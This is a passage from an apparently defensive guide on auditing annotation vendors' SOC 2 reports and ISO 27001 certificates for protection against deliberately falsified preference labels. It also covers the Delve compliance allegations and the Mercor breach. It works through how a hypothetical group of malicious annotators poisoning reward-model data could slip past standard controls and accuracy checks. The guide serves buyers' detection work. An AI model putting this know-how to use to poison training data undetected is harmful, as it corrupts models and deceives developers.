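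To meet CC7.2, a labelling company could compare each annotator's labels with other people's labels for the same items, investigate unusual patterns and list this as a control. The auditor of a type 2 report would then test whether the company ran the comparisons and followed up the results. Monitoring that is less relevant to label integrity can also satisfy the criterion, so an assessor has to read the control itself.

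**Vendors (CC9.2).** A company must assess and manage the risks from its vendors. METR's written agreements contain security commitments, and it keeps an inventory of critical vendors and reviews those vendors at least once a year. An auditor would inspect the agreements and the record of the last review. The AICPA's points of focus also cover risks from the vendors' suppliers and regular reviews of vendor performance.

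For an annotation vendor, this is the main common criterion that applies to a staffing agency outside the examination. An agency could sign the agreement, present its own SOC 2 report and pass the annual review while one of its managers controlled 20 annotator accounts. The assessor should ask whether the vendor's review of the agency covered any labels made by the agency's workers, or only documents.

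Criterion CC8.1 also matters for bulk changes, because it requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". Labelling instructions are arguably procedures, and finished labels are data. On this reading, CC8.1 would require approval when a project manager rewrites the instructions. METR's controls under CC8.1 concern software and infrastructure, as expected for a technology platform. If an annotation vendor's controls also cover only those areas, its report gives no assurance about changes to instructions, and an assessor should ask for the approval history of the instructions used on the buyer's project.

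### What processing integrity adds

Processing integrity, an optional category, is more relevant to labels than anything in the Security category. The AICPA defines it as system processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized" to meet the company's objectives. Its five additional criteria cover the data from specification to storage. The last column of the table gives the chance that a control under each criterion would expose the ten annotators.

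| Criterion | What it requires | Possible control at an annotation vendor | Would it expose the ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI1.1 | Define the data and the service, and give customers the information they need to use them | Agreed instructions, a definition of each field and measured accuracy | Only if the vendor measures accuracy by subject or annotator |
| PI1.2 | Control the completeness and accuracy of inputs | Check that every task has a prompt, two answers and a valid choice | Unlikely, if the check covers format alone |
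| PI1.3 | Control the processing itself | Hidden test items, second opinions and correction of errors | Possibly, if they cover the targeted subject |
| PI1.4 | Deliver output completely, accurately and on time | Compare the delivered file with the vendor's database | No, because the false labels are in both |
| PI1.5 | Store inputs, unfinished work and outputs completely and accurately | Protect finished labels and keep their edit history | No, because nobody edits them afterwards |

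A vendor can meet PI1.4 and PI1.5 with the checksums, logs and access restrictions that protect labels from alteration. To learn whether annotators labeled honestly, the assessor should concentrate on PI1.1 and PI1.3, and on PI1.2 if the vendor treats the annotator's choice as an input.

### Does the definition cover deliberate mislabelling?

Under the AICPA's explanation of processing integrity, systems should also do their job free from "error, delay, omission, and unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation". People could reasonably disagree about whether this wording covers a false label from an annotator with a valid account.

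One argument for a broad reading is that the same passage covers whether systems "achieve the aim or purpose for which they exist", and a labelling system exists to record honest judgements. People are part of that system, and METR's description lists them as one of its five components, alongside infrastructure, software, data and procedures. The vendor authorises an annotator to choose the better answer under the instructions. The software also lets the annotator deliberately choose the worse one, but the vendor never authorised that, so on this reading the false label is an unauthorised manipulation. The wording of CC7.2 supports this, because authorised personnel could not take unauthorised actions if everything the software allowed counted as authorised.

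The case for a narrow reading is that the annotator's choice is an input, and processing is what happens to it afterwards. If the system stores the choice, combines it with others as specified and delivers it on time, the processing had integrity even if the choice was bad. The phrase "unauthorized or inadvertent" also omits deliberate acts by someone with authority over the data. A broader reading would also be hard to audit, because an accountant can verify that a reviewer approved a label but usually can't tell which of two medical answers is better, and would have to rely on the vendor's measurements or hire a specialist.

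The vendor's promises could settle the matter in favour of the narrow reading. Suppose the vendor has promised that 95% of its labels will be correct, and honest mistakes affect 3% of the batch. The 500 falsified labels raise the error rate to at most 3.5%, so an auditor who knew about all of them could still conclude that the vendor had met its accuracy target.

The broad reading fits the wording better, because permission to make a judgement doesn't include permission to fake one. But the narrow reading is probably a better guide to what an auditor will do without further instructions. A buyer can rely on the broad reading only if the vendor has promised honest labels and lists a control to detect dishonest ones. The assessor can look for the promise among the service commitments in the vendor's description, and for the control under PI1.2 or PI1.3. If either is missing, "processing integrity"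 on the cover isn't evidence that anyone looked for malicious annotators.

### Accuracy as a starting point for detection

One point of focus under PI1.1 could help a label buyer even if the vendor has never thought about sabotage. It suggests that companies that supply data as part of a service define what the data covers, what each field means, where the data came from and when, and which items they left out. It also suggests that they describe the data's accuracy and uncertainty.

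A vendor of preference labels could tell the buyer how often its own checks disagree with its annotators, and how precise that estimate is. The buyer would then know roughly how much honest error to expect and could investigate a batch that differs from it.

A single accuracy figure for the whole batch would not reveal the ten annotators. If 90% of the labels would otherwise be correct, the annotators' 500 reversals make about 450 correct labels wrong and about 50 wrong labels correct. Accuracy across the batch falls from 90% to 89.6%. If the vendor estimates accuracy by checking 1,000 labels at random, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, five times the drop.

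Measuring accuracy by subject can reveal much more. If all 500 reversals fall in a subject with 2,000 comparisons, accuracy there drops from 90% to 70%. Checking 100 of those labels would probably show that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was malice, unclear instructions or a hard subject. When a vendor's report includes processing integrity, the assessor should ask whether the vendor measures accuracy by subject, who measures it, and whether that person can see the annotator's answer first.

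### A label seller with a Security report

The auditor Schellman & Company examined only the Security category for Scale AI's early type 1 report, so none of the five processing integrity criteria applied. Scale AI said then that it was pursuing a type 2 report. It may have added other categories since, so a buyer should check the current report.

In 2025, press reports described spam, meaning careless or fraudulent work done for pay, in the labelling that Scale AI did for Google. The reports do not show that anyone falsified labels to change how Google's models behave, but they do describe bad labels from a vendor that had obtained a SOC 2 report. An examination of Security doesn't assess whether annotators did good work, so the bad labels don't mean the auditor made a mistake, but a buyer would be wrong to treat the report as evidence of label quality.

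### The proposed new criteria

In October 2026, the AICPA published a draft revision of the trust services criteria. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer necessary and add requirements where the AICPA thinks more attention is needed. New points of focus would cover data poisoning and training data management, as well as AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, and the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and automated decisions.

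Accounting firms are already preparing for the change. In *The future of SOC reporting*, a training session announcement, KPMG expects the new criteria to apply specifically to SOC 2 and the shorter SOC 3, whereas the current criteria also apply to other kinds of examination. KPMG lists data quality among the AI-related risks for companies to monitor, along with model reliability, bias, explainability, security, confidentiality and privacy.

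A point of focus on data poisoning would give assessors a much better basis for questions than the current references to fraud and anomalies. It is less clear how much it would change an annotation vendor's report. A vendor could read it as covering only the models it trains or uses itself, such as one that suggests labels to annotators, and not the labels it sells, which become training data for someone else's model. If points of focus remain optional, an auditor could also accept controls that don't address poisoning.

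None of the additions Umesh describes is specific to processing integrity, so the disagreement over "unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation" may remain after the revision. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. AI developers who buy labels could ask it to explicitly include data a company produces for its customers in the data poisoning point, and to include deliberate falsification by authorised people in the definition of processing integrity.

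The AICPA has also proposed changes to the rules for the vendor's description of its system, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. These changes could matter as much to label buyers, who learn from the description whether a report covers the annotators. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a separate project, a certification for AI systems that the AICPA is developing with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

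If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Most SOC 2 reports that reach a label buyer before 2028 will therefore use the current criteria. Until then, a buyer who wants an auditor to look for falsified labels can ask the vendor to add processing integrity to its SOC 2 report, with a specific promise about honest labels, or can commission a wider examination.

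## Reading an ISO 27001 certificate for label integrity

An ISO 27001 certificate is much shorter than a SOC 2 report. It is usually one or two pages long and gives the company's name, a short scope statement, some dates and perhaps a list of sites. It doesn't describe controls or give test results, so an assessor has to look for those in other documents.

### A certified management system

The certificate covers a company's information security management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to find and manage its security risks. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), sets out the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, and a company must meet all of them to claim conformity. The company has to define the system's scope (clause 4), make senior managers responsible for the system (5), assess risks and choose controls (6),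 provide competent people and the necessary documents (7), carry out its plans (8), measure and audit the results (9) and correct failures (10).

None of these clauses sets a level of accuracy for what the company sells. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), issued to the language and AI services company Lionbridge, states in small print that it does not imply that any product, process or service is certified, even within the scope. A vendor that advertises "ISO-certified labels" is therefore making a claim that no ISO 27001 auditor has checked.

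### From risks to controls

Clause 6.1.2 requires the company to identify risks "associated with the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability" of the information in scope. The company must name an owner for each risk, estimate its consequences and realistic likelihood, and compare the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. An annotation vendor must therefore assess risks to integrity as well as the risk of leaks, whereas processing integrity is optional in SOC 2.

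The company then chooses controls for the risks it wants to reduce and compares them with the standard's Annex A, a list of 93 controls, to make sure it hasn't overlooked anything. In the Statement of Applicability, it must list each necessary control, why it included it and whether it has implemented it, along with the reason for leaving out each Annex A control it excluded.

A company can therefore hold a certificate without having every control in Annex A. Most certificates don't mention exclusions, but Otabu Certification (2025) printed them on its certificate for Datamam, a data consultancy. Datamam had excluded control 5.21, on IT supply chain security, and control 5.30, on keeping IT running during a disruption. *ISO/IEC 27000*, a commentary by the consultancy IsecT, says that some readers and "inept auditors" still treat the Annex A controls as compulsory.

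The company can also add its own controls. An annotation vendor could add one that compares each annotator's labels with a second person's on every subject, and the Statement of Applicability would then list it beside the standard ones.

### Does "integrity" cover a false label?

ISO 27001 takes its vocabulary from a companion standard, ISO 27000. The 2018 edition of ISO 27000 defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", as quoted in SNIA's storage industry dictionary entry *integrity*. The draft of the next edition, in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 27000* (2025), kept those words. The final version came out in July 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). ISO 27001 refers to ISO 27000 without a date, so the latest edition applies, and a buyer who wants to put the definition in a contract should check the wording there.

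The literal meaning of "accuracy" covers the 500 falsified labels in the invented batch. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines *integrity* (2019) more narrowly, as NIST does. It requires only that nobody has altered or destroyed the data "in an unauthorized and undetected manner", and all 500 labels would meet that test. The draft of ISO 27000 also mentions the harm an organisation suffers when information "lacks or loses integrity". A label that was false from the start lacks accuracy even though it never lost it. The draft lists human error, computer-assisted fraud and sabotage among the threats to information.

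But the draft defines information security as the *preservation* of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and clause 6.1.2 of ISO 27001 concerns their *loss*. A vendor could argue that a label that was false when the annotator made it had no accuracy to preserve or lose. It could also argue that its database is accurate because it correctly records what the annotator chose.

The argument about the database is weak, because customers pay for judgements about answers, and an accurate record of a dishonest choice is no use to them. The argument about loss fits the wording of clause 6.1.2 better, but the batch as a whole is also information in the vendor's care, and each false label added makes it less accurate. On balance, the ISO definition covers deliberate mislabelling more clearly than the AICPA's wording does. But it also covers honest mistakes, so a vendor could leave all inaccurate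 labels to its quality team and never consider sabotage.

### The vendor's risk register

Whether a certified vendor guards against falsified labels depends in practice on its risk register, the list of risks it has identified and scored. Suppose two vendors score each risk by multiplying likelihood by consequence, each rated from 1 to 5, and accept any risk that scores below 8. The first has never found a falsified label, so it gives "annotator deliberately falsifies labels" a likelihood of 1 and a consequence of 4. The score is 4, so the risk's owner accepts it without any control. The second vendor gives the same risk a likelihood of 3, which raises the score to 12, and pays for second opinions on a sample of every annotator's work.

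Both vendors could be certified, because both followed their own method and recorded the result. The first vendor may sincerely believe its score, given the lack of confirmed public cases. The standard requires assessments to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", so an auditor could challenge a score that has no reasoning behind it. But an auditor with a background in information technology may not know how few falsified comparisons can corrupt a reward model. A vendor that lists only "database corruption" under integrity might also satisfy the auditor.

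The consequence score is also worth checking, because a vendor might rate the damage to its own business, such as a lost contract, as moderate, while the developer faces a model that gives harmful answers.

A buyer has some influence over the register. Under clause 4.2, the vendor must identify its "interested parties", determine their relevant requirements and decide which ones the management system will address. These can include contractual obligations, so a contract that requires honest labels gives the auditor a requirement to trace through the system. According to IsecT's commentary, the 2026 edition of ISO 27000 also counts competitors and criminals as interested parties, because security controls exist partly to protect the organisation from them. An assessor can cite that passage when asking the vendor who might want to falsify its labels.

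### The Annex A controls closest to labelling

CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* describes an annex to the rules for certification bodies. The annex lists possible evidence for each control and shows where an auditor might test a system or inspect something in person. The evidence in this table is typical of what an annotation vendor could offer.

| Control | Evidence that could satisfy an auditor | Would the ten malicious annotators still pass? |
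|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties (5.3) | A list of conflicting duties, and permissions that keep them apart | Yes. They only need to choose labels |
| Access control and access rights (5.15, 5.18) | An access policy, a current list of accounts and records of reviews | Yes. Their jobs require the access they have |
| Suppliers (5.19 to 5.22) | Security terms in contracts and records of supplier reviews | Yes, unless the reviews include labels |
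| Screening (6.1) | Background checks on a sample of staff | Probably, if they have clean records |
| Logging (8.15) | Protected logs and signs that someone analyses them | Yes. The logs show ordinary work |
| Monitoring (8.16) | Alert settings and examples of follow-up | Yes, unless the vendor monitors the labels themselves |

The screening control is weaker for annotators because checks have to be proportional to business requirements, "the classification of the information to be accessed" and the perceived risks. A vendor could therefore justify a very light check for annotators who see only harmless public prompts. Sellers also tend to present screening as protection against theft. *Why Security is Important When Considering a Labeling Platform* (McKean, 2022) advises buyers to look elsewhere if a vendor hasn't checked everyone who works for it, and gives data theft as the reason.

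An assessor looking at suppliers should concentrate on control 5.22, which requires the vendor to monitor and review a supplier's "information security practices and service delivery". If the supplier is a staffing agency, the service is labelling, so the vendor could reasonably check the agency's labels as part of that review. Control 5.21 covers IT products and services, so excluding it, as Datamam did, would matter more for a vendor that rents its labelling tool than for one that hires through an agency.

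Control 8.16 requires a company to monitor its networks, systems and applications for anomalous behaviour, and a labelling tool is an application. As with the SOC 2 monitoring criterion, a vendor could meet the control by analysing labels, but most auditors will expect only alerts for suspicious logins and malicious software.

As under SOC 2, segregation of duties protects labels more from reviewers who can overwrite them than from the ten. Good logs could show afterwards which account made each change.

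Two other controls are easy to misread. Control 5.13, "Labelling of information", covers marks such as "confidential" on documents, not training labels. Control 5.33 requires the company to protect records from "falsification". A vendor could count labels as records, but it would probably protect them only against changes after submission, with the same backups and access restrictions it uses for invoices.

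### How auditors sample

Before issuing a first certificate, the auditor reads the company's documents and then checks its practices by interviewing people and examining samples of records. Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2026) describes a three-year certificate with a surveillance audit each year, followed by a renewal audit. A surveillance audit is shorter and covers only part of the system.

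A company with many sites can get one certificate without auditors visiting every site. IAS's *IAF MD1* (2021), an accreditation body's summary of the international rules, gives the minimum number of sites to visit. This is the square root of the number of sites, rounded up, at the first audit, 0.6 times the square root at each surveillance audit, and the full square root at renewal, or 0.8 times that if the system has worked well. IAF (2023) notes that particular certification schemes may have their own sampling requirements.

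Suppose an annotation vendor has a head office and 25 labelling centres. The auditor would visit at least five centres at the first audit and three at each of the two surveillance audits. Even if the auditor chose different centres each time, 14 of the 25 could go unvisited before the renewal audit. The auditor also visits the head office every time, as European Accreditation (2023) confirmed when a reader asked about a company with two other sites. The formula saves fewer visits for a company that small, because the auditor has to visit both of the other sites at the first audit and again at renewal.

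Even when the auditor visits the right centre, they sample management records, much as in a SOC 2 examination. The auditor might pick several annotators and check their training records, background checks and permissions, or ask them how to report a security incident. The auditor would look at labels only if the vendor had made checking them part of its management system.

Audit length also depends on how many people work within the scope. Rules from 2024 introduced the idea of people who perform "certain identical activities", which ANSI links to an "effective number of personnel". A vendor's 400 annotators, who all do much the same work, could count as far fewer people when the certification body calculates the audit time. Treating them as identical is sensible for security training, but malicious annotators differ from their colleagues in how they label.

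### Scope statements from real vendors

The company decides what its own management system covers. It must consider how its activities depend on other organisations, but it can leave those organisations out of scope. Bureau Veritas (2025) certified SupportYourApp, a customer support company, with a scope that includes "data annotation and labelling services". A label buyer wants wording like this, but still has to check the site list and ask whether the people assigned to its project are in scope.

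The site list matters because the activity a certificate covers can differ between sites. *Check company, site and product certificates*, the public register of the certification body BSI, has more than one entry for certificate IS 820020, held by Appen, a large annotation vendor. One entry covers only "technical support and support management for data annotation service" and lists 11 further sites in China, Vietnam, Japan, the Philippines and Malaysia. An entry for another site under the same certificate covers "the provision of data annotation service". A buyer who saw only the certificate number could not tell which activity the auditor had examined at the site that would do the work.

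Lionbridge's scope statement includes the personnel and systems it uses for AI services, among other work. However, its ten listed sites are a head office, gaming labs and data storage locations, and none has annotation as its registered activity. The scope may still cover Lionbridge's annotators as personnel, since they may work remotely, so a buyer should ask whether it does.

A scope built around a platform is harder to interpret. In *Our Commitment to Securing Customer Data*, Liu and Levinson (2021) announced that Scale AI had obtained certification of the management system for its "AI data platform". That could cover only the software, or also the people who label on it. Scale AI's privacy policy for personnel excludes people who complete AI tasks as independent contractors of Smart Ecosystem, Inc. or its subsidiaries. The Annex A controls on screening and training apply to "personnel",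 so a vendor that defines the word this way might not apply them to its annotators, although a privacy policy doesn't determine a certificate's scope.

Home-based work should be easier to spot on newer certificates. Under the 2024 rules, the certificate of a company with few or no physical sites must state that it works remotely (IAF, 2024). That rule might not cover a vendor with several offices and thousands of home-based annotators. The *Certificate Annex* of AND Digital, a software company, has clearer wording, with a scope that expressly includes "remote working".

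Marketing material often leaves out scope. Askable Labs' *Primary data, audited end to end* (2026) compares the certifications of four data vendors in a table headed "Procurement won't be the blocker", but gives no scope statement for any of them.

### Does certification reduce incidents?

The evidence that ISO 27001 certification prevents breaches is limited. Pandey, in a thesis on the standard, compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024, and identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the most relevant areas for prevention. Forty cases is a small sample, and a sample of breaches can't show how many certified companies avoided one. Certified companies may also differ from uncertified ones in size and budget, which affect both their defences and their appeal to attackers.

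*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* instead measured how share prices moved after 111 public announcements of ISO 27001 certification. It found a positive, statistically significant reaction that varied with industry, company size and date. Investors apparently expected certification to benefit the companies financially, perhaps by helping them win customers. Their reaction doesn't show that the companies later had fewer incidents.

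Neither study measured falsified labels, and even a much larger study of reported incidents would miss any that nobody had noticed.

### Three documents to request

The assessor should first request the full certificate with its annexes, then check that the scope statement mentions annotation or labelling and see which activity is registered for each site where the work will be done. If annotators work from home or through agencies, the vendor should confirm in writing whether the scope includes them. The certificate also gives the version and date of the Statement of Applicability. For example, SupportYourApp's certificate refers to version 2.5 of 2 April 2025.

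The assessor should request that version of the Statement of Applicability and any later one. The useful parts are the entries for the controls in the table above, the reasons for any exclusions and whether the vendor has implemented each control. The assessor should also look for controls the vendor has added, especially second opinions, hidden test items or analysis of each annotator's labels by subject. If there are none, the vendor's certified system probably doesn't include a check for dishonest labels.

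The third document is the risk register with its treatment plan. Many vendors will refuse to share all of it because it describes their weaknesses, but they can provide the entries on label accuracy and on misuse by authorised people. The standard requires certified vendors to keep documented results, so they can't claim to have no such record. The assessor should look for an entry on deliberate falsification by an annotator, reviewer or subcontractor, the reasoning behind its likelihood score, the controls assigned to it and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

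## Checking that a report or certificate is genuine

A SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate is worth reading closely only if a qualified, independent auditor audited the company. An assessor can check the auditor's qualifications in public registers. Independence is harder to check, and it is the main issue in the case of Delve, a compliance company that an anonymous writer accused of writing auditors' conclusions for them.

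### Who can issue each document

Only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue a SOC 2 report, as Mondaq's *SOC 2 Isn’t a Software Feature* explains. US states issue the licences. According to SOC2Auditors, a website about choosing an auditor, the firm must also be enrolled in peer review, but AICPA membership is voluntary and doesn't authorise it to sign the report. In a peer review, another accounting firm examines the quality of the first firm's work, normally every three years.

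An ISO 27001 certificate is issued by a certification body, which audits the vendor. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks that the certification body is competent. A certification body without accreditation can still issue ISO 27001 certificates. Its audits may be good, but no accreditation body has checked them.

The auditor who tests the evidence must also be independent of whoever prepared it. Many vendors now collect their evidence on a compliance platform, such as Vanta. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that this can improve an audit, because the auditor can draw data directly from the vendor's systems instead of accepting dozens of screenshots. But if the platform also chooses the tests or writes the results, the auditor is no longer making an independent judgement.

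### Using the registers

There is no public register of SOC 2 reports, so the assessor has to check the accounting firm and then ask it about the report.

1. Get the complete report from the vendor. Note the accounting firm's name, its state, the date of the signature and the licence number, if the opinion gives one.
2. Look the firm up in the register of that state's board of accountancy. The licence should have been active on the date of the signature. Many boards also publish disciplinary orders. Minnesota Board of Accountancy's *Disciplinary and Enforcement Actions* lists them by year and warns that different people and companies can have similar names, so the assessor should confirm any match with the board.
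3. Find the firm's latest peer review. These records are public, and Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, collected 24,041 of them and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 examinations. A SOC 2 auditor needs a System Review, which covers the firm's whole system of quality control, and not the narrower Engagement Review. SOC2Auditors recommends asking for the letter accepting the completed review. The assessor should also ask whether the firm is still enrolled, because the AICPA can drop a firm or terminate its enrolment.
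4. Contact the firm using details from the state register, and ask whether it issued this report, with this date and these categories. A forger could copy a real firm's name and licence number, and the copy would pass the first three steps.
5. Ask the firm who designed the tests, what the compliance platform gave it and when, whether it has a business relationship with the platform, and how many clients it audits in a year. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from a security research company, recommends similar questions.

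For an ISO 27001 certificate, the assessor starts with the accreditation mark. The accreditation body's directory should list the certification body and show that it is accredited for ISO 27001, because a body accredited to audit quality management may not be accredited for information security. The assessor can then look up the certificate in IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates, or in the certification body's own register, such as BSI's. The company, scope, sites and expiry date should match those on the vendor's copy. If the certificate is missing, the assessor should ask the certification body before concluding that it is fake. The assessor should also ask who set up the vendor's management system, because a certification body must not audit a system it helped to design.

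These checks can show that a real, qualified firm stands behind a document, but not how carefully the firm worked.

### The Delve allegations

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, runs a platform that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports that on 18 March 2026 an anonymous author using the name DeepDelver published a long article accusing Delve of fraud. DeepDelver claims to work for one of Delve's customers.

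The main evidence is a spreadsheet with links to hundreds of clients' draft audit reports. Delve's chief executive acknowledged in an email to customers, which DeepDelver reproduces, that the spreadsheet linked to draft reports and had become public through human error.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files. The same sentence about security software on employees' devices appears in 493 of them, and another, which contains a grammatical mistake, appears in 492. The 259 type 2 reports reportedly all contain the same tests and results. Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and conclusions, although the clients had not yet supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature.

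DeepDelver also found that nonsense typed into the spreadsheet, such as "sdf", appeared in the matching report, which suggests that a script filled in a template. Two clients' published reports were reportedly the same as their drafts, apart from an auditor's digital signature.

Other allegations depend more on DeepDelver's own experience as a customer. DeepDelver alleges that Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. DeepDelver also admits that the company they work for adopted policies it knew were inaccurate.

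Delve denies the accusations, and its chief executive told customers that their reports were valid. According to TechInformed, Delve said publicly on 20 March that it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It describes the allegedly fake evidence as standard templates. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Accorp, the accounting firm that DeepDelver says signed most of the SOC 2 reports, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to a blog by Development Corporate.

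Delve's explanation, templates, could easily account for shared wording in the system descriptions, which clients often write with help. It accounts less well for identical test results. In all 259 type 2 reports, the auditor could not test a control on communicating changes in key roles, supposedly because no significant changes had occurred. If each company independently had a 95% chance of getting through its audit period without such a change, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 1 in 600,000. Even at 99% each, it would be only about 7%. The results could have been placeholders for an auditor to replace, but the two finished reports that DeepDelver compared with their drafts are evidence against this.

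If DeepDelver's counts are right, the leaked files are strong evidence that somebody reused the auditor's results. They don't show who wrote those results, whether an auditor did any testing that the reports leave out, or what Delve's managers knew.

No court, regulator or accounting body appears to have published a finding on the allegations. Lawsuits have repeated them, but a complaint contains only the plaintiffs' claims. The start-up investor Y Combinator has parted ways with Delve, according to TechDaily's online post *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*, but that was a business decision. An assessor who receives a report prepared through Delve shouldn't call it fraudulent on this evidence, but should treat the controls it describes as untested until the auditor has explained its work or a different firm has repeated that work.

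### Signs a buyer could have seen

A buyer with one report could not have known that hundreds of others were nearly identical, but the leaked files also had faults that a careful reader could have noticed in a single document.

| What DeepDelver reports | Possible innocent explanation | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A draft with one accounting firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion | Clerical error | Check the number in the state register |
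| A client's description claimed all five SOC 2 categories, but the tests covered only Security | Mistake by the client | Look for tests under PI1.1 to PI1.5 before accepting a claim of processing integrity |
| A control on buying cyber insurance, with a result about the absence of cyber incidents | Copying error | Ask the auditor for the evidence behind the result |
| Several controls the auditor could not test because there had been no incidents, role changes or departing customers | A quiet period at a small company | Compare with news of the vendor's incidents, new executives and lost customers |
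| A description of computer systems so general that it would fit almost any online business | Standard wording | Look for the labelling tool, the annotators and the export process |

The second row matters most to a label buyer, because someone who read only the description would have believed an auditor had examined processing integrity.

One of these faults could be an accident, but several in the same report are a good reason to call the auditor. A developer that buys from several vendors can also compare reports signed by the same audit firm. The system descriptions will share some wording, but the risks, sample sizes and test results should differ.

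Price and speed are also useful signs. DeepDelver says Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then agreed to $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. A buyer rarely learns what a vendor paid, but can ask when the auditor started and finished, and how many people worked on the examination.

### The accounting profession's response

Accountants were worried about this part of the market before DeepDelver's article appeared. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's article on "fast and easy" reports described dozens of companies selling SOC tools, some of which promised compliance within weeks or even hours. Most of these companies are not accounting firms and can't sign a report, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to sign for them. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the journal that any five reports from such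 a source can be "exactly the same, with a different client logo".

The accountants in the article compete with cheaper firms, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. The companies selling the tools reply that they have made SOC 2 more efficient and easier to obtain, which may also be true.

The article also warns that a rushed auditor may rely too heavily on inquiry, meaning asking the client whether a control works and accepting the answer. An assessor can check for this in the auditor's tests, which a type 2 report describes. If the vendor claims to review a sample of every annotator's labels, "inquired of management" is much weaker evidence than "inspected the review records for 25 annotators".

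*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes guidance the AICPA issued to peer reviewers in May 2026. The AICPA warns that examining a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. It says the reviewer should find out how the firm uses outside platforms, whether its timetables are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the risk appears high, the reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's.

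If engagements have identical risk assessments, controls, sample sizes or tests, the reviewer will probably classify them as "nonconforming", meaning the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm is then more likely to receive a deficiency in its peer review report, and may have to change its quality management or pay an outsider to review finished work. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned early contact with the leaders of scheduled reviews of SOC 2 firms.

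This would probably catch a firm that signed hundreds of nearly identical reports, though perhaps not for years if its next review is far off. A label buyer should therefore check both the date and the result of the auditor's last peer review. If the review took place before May 2026, the reviewer may have examined only one SOC 2 engagement.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor is an annotation vendor that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026, intruders got into its systems through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI models.

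The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing its releases. Someone published malicious versions of Trivy on 19 March. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. According to TechInformed, the code was designed to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from any computer that installed it. LiteLLM said that a shared build environment, long-lived credentials and its failure to pin Trivy to a specific version worsened the damage.

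Mercor told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Unconfirmed reports also suggested that the breach had exposed datasets used by Mercor's customers and details of their secret projects. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

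Five proposed class actions followed in the first week of April, according to ComplianceHub (2026). In one, White and Beltran sued Mercor, Delve and the company behind LiteLLM in a federal court in Texas. They allege that Delve fabricated LiteLLM's certifications, which LiteLLM then displayed to users such as Mercor. Mercor appears to be connected to Delve only through LiteLLM, since ComplianceHub, citing TechCrunch, reports that Mercor was not a Delve customer. However, Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* calls both Delve and LiteLLM vendors of Mercor.

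### What Mercor and LiteLLM held

Before the attack, LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification. TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the work for both, but press accounts don't name the accounting firm or certification body that signed the documents. On 30 March, LiteLLM's chief executive announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* (Dholakia) that the company would repeat both with a different platform, Vanta, and independent auditors. LiteLLM has since announced a new SOC 2 Type 2 report. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* doesn't name the auditor or mention ISO 27001, so a buyer would have to request the report and ask about the certificate.

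White and Beltran treat LiteLLM's change of platform as an implicit admission that the earlier certifications were inadequate. LiteLLM could equally have switched to reassure customers while Delve was in the news. The attack also does not prove that the earlier audit was false. A good auditor might have noticed the long-lived credentials, but could also have missed them when checking only a sample, and companies with sound SOC 2 reports still suffer breaches.

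Less is public about Mercor. Mercor's *Security GRC Lead* (2026), a job advertisement from 9 September, describes continuous SOC 2 Type 2 monitoring in Vanta and an ISO 27001 programme that is "standing up now". Mercor therefore probably had no ISO 27001 certificate in March. The advertisement doesn't establish whether Mercor had a SOC 2 report then, or who signed it. The new hire would be the company's first specialist in governance, risk and compliance, and would build its formal programme for reviewing suppliers. This suggests that Mercor's supplier reviews were still fairly undeveloped months after it was breached through a supplier.

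### Whether anyone altered labels

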